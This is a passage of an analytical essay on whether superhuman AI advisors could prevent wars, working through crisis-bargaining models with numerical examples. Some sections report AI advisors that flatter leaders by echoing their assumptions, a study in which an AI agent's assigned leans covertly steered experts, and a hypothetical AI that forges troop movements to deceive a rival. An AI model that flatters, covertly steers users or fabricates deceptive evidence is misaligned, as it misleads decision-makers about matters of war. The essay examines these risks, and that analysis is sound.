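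The leader controls a share *a* of his country's wealth and would receive a share *a*′ of the spoils. His political bias is the ratio *B* = *a*′/*a*. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as his country would, while one with a bias above 1 gives the gains too much weight. If his chance of winning is *p*, he wants war when

*B* × *p* × *G* × (rival's wealth) > [*C* + (1 − *p*) × *G*] × (own wealth).

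In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each country 10 (*C* = 0.1), and the winner takes 40 from the loser (*G* = 0.4). Each country's expected gain is 0.5 × 40 = 20 and its expected loss is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so war leaves it 10 worse off on average.

Suppose the country's leader controls 10% of its wealth but would keep 30% of any spoils, which gives him a bias of 3. His expected gain is 30% of the country's expected gain of 20, or 6, and his expected loss is 10% of its expected loss of 30, or 3. He therefore expects to gain 3 overall from a war that he expects to leave his country 10 worse off. In this example, any leader with a bias above 1.5 wants to fight.

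The rival may be able to pay the biased leader not to fight. A rival leader with a bias of 1 would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, and the biased leader's 30% share of that payment would be 3, exactly what he expects from fighting. But if his bias were 4, he would need a payment of 12.5, which is more than the rival would pay. If both leaders have a bias of 3, each prefers war to peace, and no payment can prevent war.

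The same numbers show how such a leader differs from one who is mistaken. In the table, the expected gains include the leader's bias.

| Leader | Believed chance of winning | Bias | Expected gain | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 0.7 | 1 | 28 | 22 | War |
| Mistaken, then corrected | 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 30 | Peace |
| Well informed, gains personally | 0.5 | 3 | 60 | 30 | War |

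An advisor can stop the mistaken leader by lowering his estimate from 0.7 to 0.5. The leader who gains personally from war might find it most useful for planning a better attack. The advisor could do more good if this leader's cabinet or parliament saw the same forecast, because they would learn that the country should expect to lose. The two types overlap, since a leader who would gain from a war has a motive to believe he will win.

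Jackson and Morelli define a leader's bias as the ratio of his share of the gains from war to his share of the costs. The gains can include personal recognition, power and a better chance of re-election as well as money. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1 and be more cautious than his country would like. Jackson and Morelli call their treatment of politics crude, and a real leader's bias can't be calculated from financial records. But they prove that two leaders with a bias of 1 never fight if their countries can make payments to each other and commit to peace afterwards. Superhuman advisors on both sides should therefore help most between governments whose leaders share the costs of war with everyone else.

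Citizens may even prefer a biased leader, because he can extract payments from other countries. This is risky when they choose him without knowing what a future war would be worth. In the example, a leader with a bias of 3 gets his country a payment of 10 if the victor would take 40% of the loser's wealth. If the victor would take 60%, the same leader demands more than the rival will pay, and the countries fight. A good forecast could prevent that war if citizens had it when they chose their leader, but it would come too late if it first reached him in office.

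A rival can also change a leader's incentives. Trager argues in *A Preference for War* (2024) that belligerent rhetoric from foreign leaders makes compromise look imposed from abroad, which pushes leaders at home towards war. An advisor could warn its own leader that a threatening speech might make it too politically damaging for the rival leader to give way.

### Advice that strengthens a mistake

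A leader might ignore good advice, but an advisor could also make his errors worse. AI developers train their systems partly on people's approval of the answers, which can teach a system to agree with its user. A president who asks why a rival is bluffing may get a polished argument that it is, instead of a warning that it might not be.

Human advisors flatter leaders too, but leaders know that flatterers want something. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". If a president tells an AI advisor that his counterpart seemed sincere at a summit, and the AI uses that impression in its assessment, the president may mistake the assessment for independent confirmation.

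Experimental evidence suggests that people can absorb an AI system's leanings without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of several analytical choices, a coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The experts followed the agent on 86% of these choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's lean also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

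The experts' willingness to change their minds is encouraging for the third premise, but they were following leans that had been assigned to the agent at random. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance, while its leans on the earlier analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations. A leader who prides himself on rejecting a machine's conclusions might still accept the assumptions that lead to them. But a leader in a crisis may be harder to sway because, unlike the experts, he often has his career or reputation staked on one option.

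Deference may also weaken commanders' ability to catch an advisor's mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that automation bias, the habit of deferring to machines, erodes it. Following a superhuman advisor will usually be right, but a commander who has done so for ten years may struggle to recognise when it is wrong.

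AI output can be false, like the report about a Chinese ship that came to light in September 2026. But Slovic and Lin argue that accurate information can be dangerous too, in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). They worry about leaders who receive warnings, images and interpretations faster than they can digest them, and who rely on feelings that respond poorly to large numbers.

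Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a city would end the war sooner and spare American troops. Among respondents told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. The share was only slightly lower, at 27.6%, among those told that it would kill 2 million.

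When respondents then saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. The smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. Every respondent had explicit casualty figures, so better figures would not have solved the problem. An advisor that listed every military option could therefore make a leader more willing to use a nuclear weapon. The respondents were ordinary citizens, and a president advised by officials might think harder, though he would also have much less time.

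### An advisor that can afford to disagree

A good reply to the worry about flattery is that an AI advisor has no career to protect. Golikov risked his life if he contradicted Stalin, and even in a democracy an official who keeps objecting may lose access to the leader. An AI advisor can disagree in private, where the leader can change his mind without losing face, and can repeat its objection every day without getting tired or resentful.

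An advisor could also make its disagreement with a leader specific by asking him to say in advance what he would expect to see if he were right. He may find it harder to dismiss his own test than someone else's warning. In April 1941, for example, an advisor in Moscow could have asked Stalin what he would expect to see by June if the German army were only bluffing, recorded his answer, and reminded him of it in June.

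However, the people who maintain the advisor do have careers, and under a leader like Stalin they also fear for their families. They can adjust it until it stops causing trouble, and a leader who dislikes its answers can order another one. An AI advisor's disagreement may also carry less weight than a person's. When a foreign minister resigns in protest, colleagues notice because he has given up something valuable. An AI advisor gives up nothing no matter how often it objects, so leaders would have to be persuaded by its record of being right. The reply is therefore most convincing where a leader wants honest criticism but his staff are too timid to offer it.

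### The Carnegie exercise on Taiwan

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, report on a workshop they ran for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. They asked technology and regional experts to consider how widespread advanced AI would affect the American response to an invented crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. They offered the experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences.

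The experts immediately wanted to know how the AI system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its advice against the views of the human experts in the room rather than simply accept it. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions down, although people often expect it to speed them up. Leaders would also lose time working out what was real. The scenario included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which could create public pressure for a tougher response even after officials had exposed it. Slower decisions might let an adversary seize the initiative, but they could also give leaders more time to consider alternatives.

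The workshop concluded that an AI system could either reduce groupthink or make it worse. The system could challenge the group's assumptions, attack its preferred plan and suggest options nobody had considered. But if officials thought the system knew everything, they might all converge on its view. One expert compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. An advisor with a superb record would make this problem worse, because a junior analyst who noticed a real mistake in its advice would have even more reason to assume he was wrong.

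Chivvis and Kavanagh also expected AI to strengthen whichever part of the government built it. A system reflects its developers' assumptions, and the departments with the most money will probably build the best systems. In the United States, that could give the Defense Department more influence over decisions in a crisis. DiNapoli's *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) discusses a model centred on the Oval Office instead. Such a model might reduce the military's advantage, but it would give the president more control over the system that is supposed to correct him.

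The experts found it especially hard to read China's intentions when they could not tell whether a human or a machine was choosing its moves. An aggressive act might reflect policy or a malfunction, and Chivvis and Kavanagh feared that officials would tend to assume it was deliberate.

In the exercise, experts discussed an imaginary system, and no comparison group handled the same crisis without AI. Its conclusions are therefore informed guesses, and the experts' suspicion may partly reflect how new the technology was in 2024. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought that policymakers' training and previous experience with a system could determine whether it helped or harmed. Officials who had spent a year comparing its forecasts with events would know roughly when to trust it, while those who first used it during a blockade would have to learn this during the crisis.

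## Private information and the incentive to bluff

A leader who trusts his advisor completely still learns only what the evidence supports, and his rival controls some of that evidence. Private information, the first of Fearon's two obstacles to a deal, may therefore remain even with excellent advice. A superhuman advisor might see through many of a rival's bluffs, but if both sides have equally capable advisors, the rival has equally good help in preparing them.

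### Why a state's word is not enough

Suppose again that A and B dispute land worth 100, and that A would win a war with probability 0.6 and lose 10 by fighting. B is now one of two types. A tough B loses 5 by fighting, while a weak B loses 25, perhaps because its public would turn against the war sooner. B knows its type, but A does not.

War is worth 50 to A, 35 (40 − 5) to a tough B and 15 (40 − 25) to a weak B. A makes one final demand, and B must accept it or fight. If A demands 65, B keeps 35 and both types accept, assuming a state gives way when it has nothing to gain by fighting. If A demands 85, B keeps 15, so a weak B accepts and a tough B fights.

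A tough B would like to tell A that it is tough. But a weak B would say the same thing, because its share would rise from 15 to 35 if A believed it. Since both types would make the same announcement, A learns nothing from it.

A therefore has to choose its demand based on how likely B is to be weak. If *q* is that probability, demanding 85 brings A an average of 85*q* + 50(1 − *q*), while demanding 65 guarantees 65. The higher demand is better when *q* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. War follows whenever A makes the higher demand and B turns out to be tough, even though A reasoned correctly from everything it knew.

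Talk can sometimes show how willing a state is to fight. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, studied a model in which both sides share the benefits of avoiding war, unlike in the example, where A takes them all. In this model, a state that demands more can convince its rival that it would fight for more, even though making the demand does it no direct harm. This works only if a credible high demand sometimes fails to bring a good outcome, because otherwise every state would make one.

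### Advantages that vanish when revealed

Some states could prove their strength but prefer not to. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have found many easy ways to reveal their capabilities credibly. They may still hide them, because an enemy that doesn't know their capabilities may choose a worse strategy.

Suppose a tough B has secretly mined the valley through which A would attack. If A attacks without knowing this, its chance of winning is only 0.4, and war is worth 60 − 5 = 55 to B. If A finds out, it will take another route, and its chance returns to 0.6.

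A does not know about the mines and demands 65, which leaves B 35. B could justify a demand for more only by proving that the mines exist, but A would then avoid them, and war would again be worth only 35 to B. So B fights. War is really worth only 30 to A, and both sides would have preferred any division that gave A between 30 and 45.

If A's advisor found the mines, A could change its route and B would accept 35. Good intelligence would prevent a war but leave B worse off, so B has a strong reason to use its own advisor to hide the mines better.

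### How better intelligence can raise the risk of war

Suppose A initially believes there is a 0.4 chance that B is weak. This is below 3/7, so A demands 65 and there is no war. A then gets an advisor that identifies B's type correctly 80% of the time.

In 100 such crises, B is weak in 40 and tough in 60. The advisor reports "weak" in 32 of the crises where B is weak and, by mistake, in 12 of those where B is tough. After a "weak" report, the chance that B is weak is 32 in 44, or 73%, so A demands 85. B refuses in the 12 crises where the report was wrong, and the risk of war across all 100 rises from zero to 12%.

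Listening to the advisor raises A's average result, counting the wars, from 65 to 69.6 and lowers a weak B's from 35 to 19. A would therefore want this advisor even if it knew beforehand that the advice would sometimes lead to war.

The effect depends on how accurate the advisor is and on what A would have done without it:

| Advisor's accuracy | Risk of war if A starts at 0.4 | Risk of war if A starts at 0.5 |
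|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 24% | 20% |
| 80% | 12% | 10% |
| 95% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Imperfect intelligence makes a government that would otherwise be cautious more dangerous, but it makes one that would otherwise gamble safer, because that government now holds back from rivals that look tough. For the cautious government, the risk is greatest when the advisor is about 53% accurate, which is barely accurate enough to act on, and falls steadily as accuracy improves. A superhuman advisor should do little harm if its accuracy is close to 100%, so the risk depends largely on whether a determined rival can keep it from being that accurate.

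Arena and Wolford reached a related result in *Arms, Intelligence, and War* (2012). In their model, as Fey describes it in *Learning to Fight* (2015), a state chooses how much to invest in arms and in intelligence, and then gets an imperfect reading of its opponent's strength. They showed that a state may rationally choose a level of intelligence gathering at which some readings make war more likely than if it had gathered none. This does not mean that intelligence makes war more likely on average.

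Fey's own model shows why the difference matters. B knows A's chance of winning, but to A any value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. A then gets one piece of news, perhaps from a skirmish, which is more likely to be good the stronger A is. If the two sides' combined costs of fighting are 20, the risk of war without any news is 80%. Bad news raises the risk to 84%, because A lowers its demand, but not by enough to satisfy an opponent that is probably stronger than A had thought. Good news lowers it to about 67%. Good and bad news are equally likely, so the average risk falls to about 76%.

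Fey also shows that in some cases even a long series of such hints will almost certainly make war more likely, and the risk disappears only as the uncertainty disappears.

An advisor can also create private information by telling a state about itself. Suppose B does not know whether it is tough or weak, and has a 0.4 chance of being weak. On average it expects to lose 13 by fighting, so war is worth 27 to it, and A can safely demand 73. If B's advisor secretly discovers that B is tough, war is worth 35 to B, so it will refuse that demand and fight. If A had known that B had checked, it would have demanded only 65.

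In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) analyse this kind of secret self-examination, such as Russia's use of its 1999 Zapad military exercise partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. They find that war is most likely when such learning is moderately costly, because the rival then cannot be sure whether it has happened. If learning is very expensive, both sides stay ignorant and at peace. If it is cheap, both sides expect it and adjust, although some risk of war remains. Cheap and widely available advisors might therefore be less dangerous than the expensive exercises and secret studies that states rely on now.

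### What a superhuman advisor could infer

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI will shorten how long states can keep secrets. They distinguish between social and technological secrets. Social secrets are facts about the human world, such as what ministers said when they discussed war plans. These stay secret because of security measures and because people are hard to predict. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world, such as a trick in weapons physics. For example, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others described it openly.

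An advisor could discover a technological secret without spying, because physics and mathematics are the same in both states. But this would show only that a weapon is possible, not whether B had built it, how many it had or where it kept them. If B has mined a valley, for example, A cannot work out which one from knowing how mines work.

Social secrets matter more for judging whether B is tough. Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in an extreme case, AI might roughly reconstruct what a cabinet said in private without any leak or hidden microphone. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told them that enemies could use AI to find American forces from patterns in how they operate. Pruet and colleagues leave open how far AI could go. They also warn that understanding a rival better can encourage adventurism by making a state confident that it would win.

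No advisor can discover resolve that has not yet formed. B's ministers may never have considered how many lives the disputed land is worth, and might split evenly if A forced them to decide. Nothing in their files or their heads would settle whether B is tough, so even the best possible advisor could only put the chance that it is at 50%. A would gamble at those odds, and half of such crises would end in war. B's own advisor could not predict the result either. The situation resembles the coin toss in *War Is in the Error Term*.

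A rival can also stage evidence. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, and A's advisor reads honest evidence correctly 95% of the time. A then demands 65 if B looks tough and 85 if B looks weak, and the risk of war is only 2%. Now suppose B's advisor can make a weak B look tough just as reliably, with invented troop movements and defiant cabinet minutes that it lets A intercept.

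A's advisor knows that B can do this, so it can no longer rely on evidence of toughness. A still puts the chance that B is weak at 0.6 and demands 85 whether B is weak or tough, which raises the risk of war to 40%. The deception doesn't help a weak B, which still gets only 15. But if A had initially put the chance that B is weak at 0.4, the same deception would have kept A cautious and prevented war.

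Staging may not be so easy, because a forger has to keep thousands of details consistent and an investigator needs to find only one mistake. But B's advisor could test its forgeries on a system much like A's before using them. Nobody knows which advantage would be greater when both advisors are superhuman.

### Signals that a weak state would not copy

A weak state can say whatever a tough one says, so a tough state has to show its toughness by doing something a weak one would not. Spending money is often not enough. Suppose A and B now share the gains from avoiding war, and A offers B 40 if it thinks B is tough and 30 if it thinks B is weak. A weak B gains 10 if A thinks it is tough, so a military parade would have to cost more than 10 to deter it from bluffing. But a tough B can get 35 by refusing the offer of 30 and fighting, so convincing A that it is tough gains it only 5, and it would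 not pay for the parade either.

Running a risk of war works better, because war hurts a weak B more than a tough one. Suppose B can send warships into disputed waters, with a 50% chance that fighting breaks out. A weak B would get 27.5 on average if it sent them, less than the 30 it gets by keeping them at home. A tough B would get 37.5 on average, more than the 35 it would get by rejecting A's lower offer and fighting. Only a tough B sends the ships, so A learns whether B is tough.

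But half of the crises with a tough B now end in war. That is better than the certain war that follows if A mistakes a tough B for a weak one, but much worse than if A had offered 40. An advisor could help B avoid taking more risk than necessary, but it could not make the signal safe, because in this example a weak B would also take any risk below 40%.

Military signals can also change the strength they are supposed to reveal. Slantchev (2004) notes that mobilising an army costs a state money whatever happens next, but also raises its chance of winning and so gives it less reason to back down. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, describe a disagreement over whether such moves make threats credible because backing down after a public show of force would hurt a leader's political standing and reputation, or because the moves shift the balance of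 power. A rival's advisor should find a shift in power easier to check, since it can count troops in satellite photographs but has to guess how much a leader would suffer for retreating.

### Proof that both sides can check

B could instead open its records to inspectors. If a strong B could prove that a war would cost it only 5, a weak B could no longer bluff, because A would see a refusal to open the records as a sign of weakness. Superhuman advisors would help by checking huge numbers of documents for forgeries.

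Resolve is harder to prove, because no inspector can measure how many casualties a public would tolerate. Proof also fails when it would give away an advantage. If B has mined the valley, it will refuse inspection even if B is tough, so A can't treat refusal as a sign of weakness.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that would exchange secrets and then forget them. Such delegates might avoid this problem, since one could confirm that war was worth 55 to B without mentioning the mines. But A would still learn that B's position was stronger than it looked, and A's advisor would start searching for the reason. If it found the mines before the two sides signed an agreement, B would lose its advantage.

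### When any procedure can guarantee peace

These remedies might fail only because nobody has designed a good enough negotiating procedure. Fey and Ramsay tested this possibility in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) by considering together all possible procedures in which either side can always reject a settlement and fight.

They relied on a theorem called the revelation principle. However complicated a bargaining procedure is, if each side does the best it can given how the other behaves, a much simpler procedure will produce the same results. In the simpler procedure, each side just reports its private information, and neither gains by lying. So if no procedure of this simple kind can guarantee peace, no procedure can.

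The answer depends on what the states are hiding. If they are uncertain only about each other's costs or resolve, some procedure can always keep the peace. In the tough-or-weak example, an arbitrator could propose 60 for A and 40 for B. Both sides would prefer this to war because each would get what it could expect to win without the costs of fighting.

However, a tough B and a weak B must get the same expected terms, because if a tough B got more, a weak B would claim to be tough. Fey and Ramsay prove that this holds for every procedure that always avoids war, so a state can gain from its resolve only by risking war, as B did with its warships. States that care deeply about a dispute may resent such terms. A may not want the arbitrator either, since it can get 65 by making its own safe demand.

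Private information about strength is a harder problem. Suppose B's army is equally likely to be good or bad, and only B knows which. A's chance of winning is 0.4 against the good army and 0.8 against the bad one, so the average is still 0.6. A loses 10 by fighting and B loses 5.

If B has the good army, it expects 55 from war, so any procedure that guarantees peace must give it at least 55. The procedure must give B the same amount if it has the bad army, because B would otherwise claim to have the good one. That leaves A with at most 45, but A can expect 50 from fighting. So no procedure can guarantee peace, however cleverly an advisor designs it.

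In general, a procedure can guarantee peace only if the two sides' combined costs of war, as a share of the prize, are at least as large as the difference between two averages. The first is A's chance of winning when A is as strong as it could be, averaged over B's possible strengths. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is A's chance of winning when B is as strong as it could be, averaged over A's possible strengths. In the example the difference is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the combined costs would have to be at least 20, but they are only 15. An outside power could make up the shortfall by adding 5 to the settlement. If the combined costs exceed the whole prize, some procedure can always guarantee peace. Fey and Ramsay think real disputes rarely meet that condition, although a nuclear war over a strip of land surely would.

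Advisors can therefore help even if their analysis is imperfect. Suppose better analysis of B's army narrows A's possible chances of winning from 0.4 or 0.8 to 0.55 or 0.65. A guarantee of peace is then possible if the combined costs of war are at least 5, and here they are 15. The two governments would still have to choose a procedure that provides this guarantee.

The theory also assumes that every crisis ends in either a settlement or a war. In Fey and Ramsay's model, a state that privately expects lower costs from war does at least as well overall, and is at least as likely to fight, as one that expects higher costs. *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options* (Kenkel and Schram, 2023) adds measures such as sanctions, cyberattacks and support for rebels. With these options, a state that privately expects to do better in a war may be less likely to fight, or may get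 a worse settlement.

### A mediator both sides trust

Even when no procedure can guarantee peace, some make war less likely than others. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who talks to each side confidentially but cannot force either to accept a proposal. Suppose two states dispute a prize of 100, and war would destroy 20 of it. Each state is strong with probability 0.4 and weak otherwise. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state can expect 60 and the weak one 20. Two states of equal strength can expect 40 each.

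In the model, the risk of war is at least 40% if the two sides exchange no information. Simple direct talks can lower it to about 13%, and the best mediator can lower it to 10%.

If both states claim to be weak, the mediator proposes an equal split. If one claims to be strong and the other weak, she proposes 60 for the strong one in three-quarters of cases and an equal split in the rest. If both claim to be strong, she proposes an equal split in three-eighths of cases and otherwise walks out, and they fight. The threat of a walkout deters weak states from claiming to be strong.

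A strong state that hears a proposal of 50 cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. In this example the two are equally likely, so fighting is worth 50 on average and the state has no reason to refuse. By withholding this information, a mediator who cannot enforce her proposals keeps the peace as often as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

Hörner and colleagues cite figures showing that mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those after 1989. But the mediator in their model must be willing to walk out even when she could still propose a settlement. If she cannot commit to that, she may do no better than direct talks. An AI mediator might keep to such a rule more reliably than a diplomat who badly wants an agreement, provided both sides could inspect and trust the AI. Hörner and colleagues also note that Fey and Ramsay found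 no advantage for a mediator over direct talks when the private information concerns the costs of war. A mediator may therefore add little in a case like the tough-or-weak example.

Superhuman advisors could make this kind of mediation harder. The strong state accepts 50 only because it does not know whether its opponent is weak. If its advisor has already estimated an 80% chance that the opponent is weak, fighting is worth 56, and the state will reject the mediator's proposal.

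## Whether two excellent advisors would come to agree

Secrets can leave two well-advised governments with different estimates of who would win a war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought such disagreement was the usual cause of war. In *The Causes of War* (1973), he argued that diplomatic crises end in fighting when the two sides hold "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". Whichever side had overrated its strength then learns its mistake by fighting.

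In the bargaining model, Blainey's rivals are mutually optimistic. If A's advisor puts A's chance of winning at 0.7 and B's advisor puts B's chance at 0.7, at least one advisor must be wrong. Two superhuman advisors would notice this if they learned each other's estimates. Whether they would then agree depends on whether each has reason to revise its own estimate or can reasonably attribute the gap to the other's mistakes.

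### Aumann's theorem

Two people have a common prior if they would have assigned the same probabilities to everything before either received any private evidence. A fact is common knowledge if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows, until one student says it aloud and it becomes common knowledge.

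Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have a common prior, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on quite different evidence.

In his illustration, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each privately tosses it once. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made. Someone who saw three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so the listener can't tell how much evidence the estimate is based on.

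In another of Aumann's examples, recast here as a war, agreement takes several rounds. There are four equally likely situations, and each side's spies can tell only some of them apart.

| Situation | Who would win | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 2 | B | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | B | It is 3 or 4 | It is 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4 | A | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 |

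The true situation is 1. A puts its own chance of winning at 1/2, while B puts A's chance at 1/3 and its own at 2/3, so the two sides are mutually optimistic. A announces 1/2, and B learns nothing, because A would announce that in every situation. B announces 1/3, which rules out situation 4. A already knew the situation was not 4, so it announces 1/2 again. B can now infer that the situation is 1 or 2, because if A had been unsure between 3 and 4, it would have concluded 3 and lowered its estimate to zero. B therefore moves to 1/2 as well.

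Each side could have worked out the other's estimate before anyone spoke, but they still disagreed until the estimates became common knowledge.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that such exchanges always end in agreement if each side can distinguish only a finite number of situations. But the two sides may repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before one of them changes its estimate. They may also agree on a different estimate from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence, although this is rare.

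One of the rare cases would arise if A had built one of two secret missiles, B had built a defence against one of them, and A would win only if its missile got through. If all the combinations are equally likely, both sides put A's chance of winning at 1/2 and have nothing more to discuss, though anyone who could see both arsenals would know the winner. Suppose instead that B's defence is 60% likely to be the one that stops the first missile. A's estimate is then 0.4 if it has the first missile and 0.6 if it has the second, so B can infer from an honest estimate which missile A has. Honest estimates can reveal almost as much as the secrets behind them, so a state that hides its missiles will want to hide its estimates too.

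### Willingness to fight as evidence

Rivals might still learn each other's estimates from each other's actions. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

Alice and Bob will never play, whatever numbers they hold. A 4 beats three of the six numbers Bob could have and loses to only two. But Bob reasons in the same way and will not play with a 3 or less, so if he agrees to play, Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore decline with a 4, and so should Bob. A 5 can then at best tie too, because the only opponents left hold a 5 or a 6. That leaves only players with 6s, who would tie and lose their fees.

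Fey and Ramsay proved that the same holds for war when the two states have a common prior, war happens only if both stand firm, either can choose a negotiated settlement instead, and the start of a war is a public event. To see why, suppose a settlement would split the land 50–50 and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the land by fighting. Each side will then fight only if it expects to win at least 60% of the time. When war is about to begin, both know it, so each can estimate how often it would win across all the situations in which both choose to fight. Because the states have a common prior, the two estimates must add up to 100%, so they can't both be at least 60%.

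The result still holds under some kinds of bad reasoning, such as ignoring unwelcome news or failing to notice what the absence of a warning implies. It can fail if a leader is certain of something false. Fey and Ramsay's intuition is that if both sides have a hotline and know they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with a proposal the other will accept.

If they are right, good advice could prevent wars without either state revealing anything on purpose. Each state's advisor would only have to ask what the other state must know to be willing to fight.

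### Whether one side can impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that in this model either side can force peace on a rival that would rather fight. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning and would lose a quarter of the prize's value by fighting, so war is worth 25 out of 100 to each. The available settlement gives one state 80 and the other 20. The second state would do better by fighting, but it can't, because the first can choose to negotiate. Neither side is uncertain about anything, so the peace results from either side's power to prevent war and shows nothing about optimism.

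They return to the standard model, in which one state makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. The earlier example of B's secret army has this form. War costs A 10 and B 5. A's chance of winning is 0.4 if B's army is good and 0.8 if it is bad. The two cases are equally likely, so A puts its own chance at 0.6. If B's army is good, B also puts its own chance at 0.6. Both sides have reasoned perfectly from the same prior, yet their estimates add up to 1.2.

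As with the tough and weak versions of B, A does better on average with a risky demand of 85, which yields 57.5, than with a safe demand, which yields 45. War follows if B's army is good. A would make the safe demand only if it thought the chance of a good army was above 73%. War therefore occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic, A because it thinks a bad army is likely enough and B because its army is good.

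Fey and Ramsay had already considered models like this one. Once B refuses, A knows that B's army is good and would like to improve its offer, but the model doesn't allow a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar reply that a second offer may not help. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and each side loses 10 if they fight. A does best by first offering B 15, which only the weakest B accepts. After a refusal, A could guarantee peace by offering 65, but offering 40 still gives A slightly more on average (37.5 rather than 35). A therefore risks war even though it knows that B is stronger than it had hoped. If A could always make a new offer before B was able to attack, A would never have to concede anything.

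They also think the comparison with a game of dice is misleading. Alice gains nothing by pretending to have a high number, so her willingness to play is good evidence that she has one. But a weak state in a crisis has reason to bluff, so its rival's advisor can't treat a threat as equally good evidence of strength.

Slantchev and Tarar have the better case about real crises, since a dissatisfied state can attack without its neighbour's consent. The inference Fey and Ramsay describe is still valuable, because a rival's refusal to settle is evidence of its strength, and leaders who ignore that evidence will overrate their chances. An excellent advisor would point this out every time, which would make some wars less likely but would not rule out war.

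In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay answered that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism doesn't always lead to war, and war can occur without it. The example with tough and weak versions of B shows how war can occur without mutual optimism. Everyone agreed that A would win with probability 0.6, but A still provoked a war by misjudging how much B minded fighting. Perfect agreement between advisors about the odds would not prevent wars of this kind.

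### Rivals who start from different beliefs

The theorem also assumes a common prior. Smith and Stam (2004) dropped that assumption in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*. In their model, two states begin with different beliefs about who would eventually win, and they bargain while fighting a war in which the advantage shifts back and forth. Each state can know exactly what the other believes without changing its own belief in response, because it doesn't think the other has any evidence that it lacks.

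A simpler example shows how fighting can bring such states closer to agreement. Suppose A and B each begin as confident as if their own army had won four of six earlier clashes. Each puts its own chance of winning the war at 0.67, and the two estimates add up to 1.33, which is too high for a deal if war costs each side 10. They then fight six clashes and win three each. Each now puts its own chance at 7 in 12, or 0.58, and the total falls to 1.17, just low enough for a deal. More clashes would bring the estimates closer still. This fits Smith and Stam's finding that later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one.

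States also learn from each other's offers. In Slantchev's model (*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, 2003), making and refusing offers reveals more than battles do, even though states can manipulate their offers but not the results of battles. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, notes that fully rational opponents should learn from bargaining and settle quickly. Even if excellent advisors fail to prevent a war caused by mutual optimism, they might shorten it.

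Fey and Ramsay objected to the idea of different priors in *The Common Priors Assumption* (2005). They argued that if people's beliefs differ because of education, culture or experience, they have different information, and a common prior can account for that. If the beliefs differ for no such reason, saying that the difference causes wars is like saying that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam replied in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006) that their own approach was a useful way to study how rational opponents who disagree might settle during a war.

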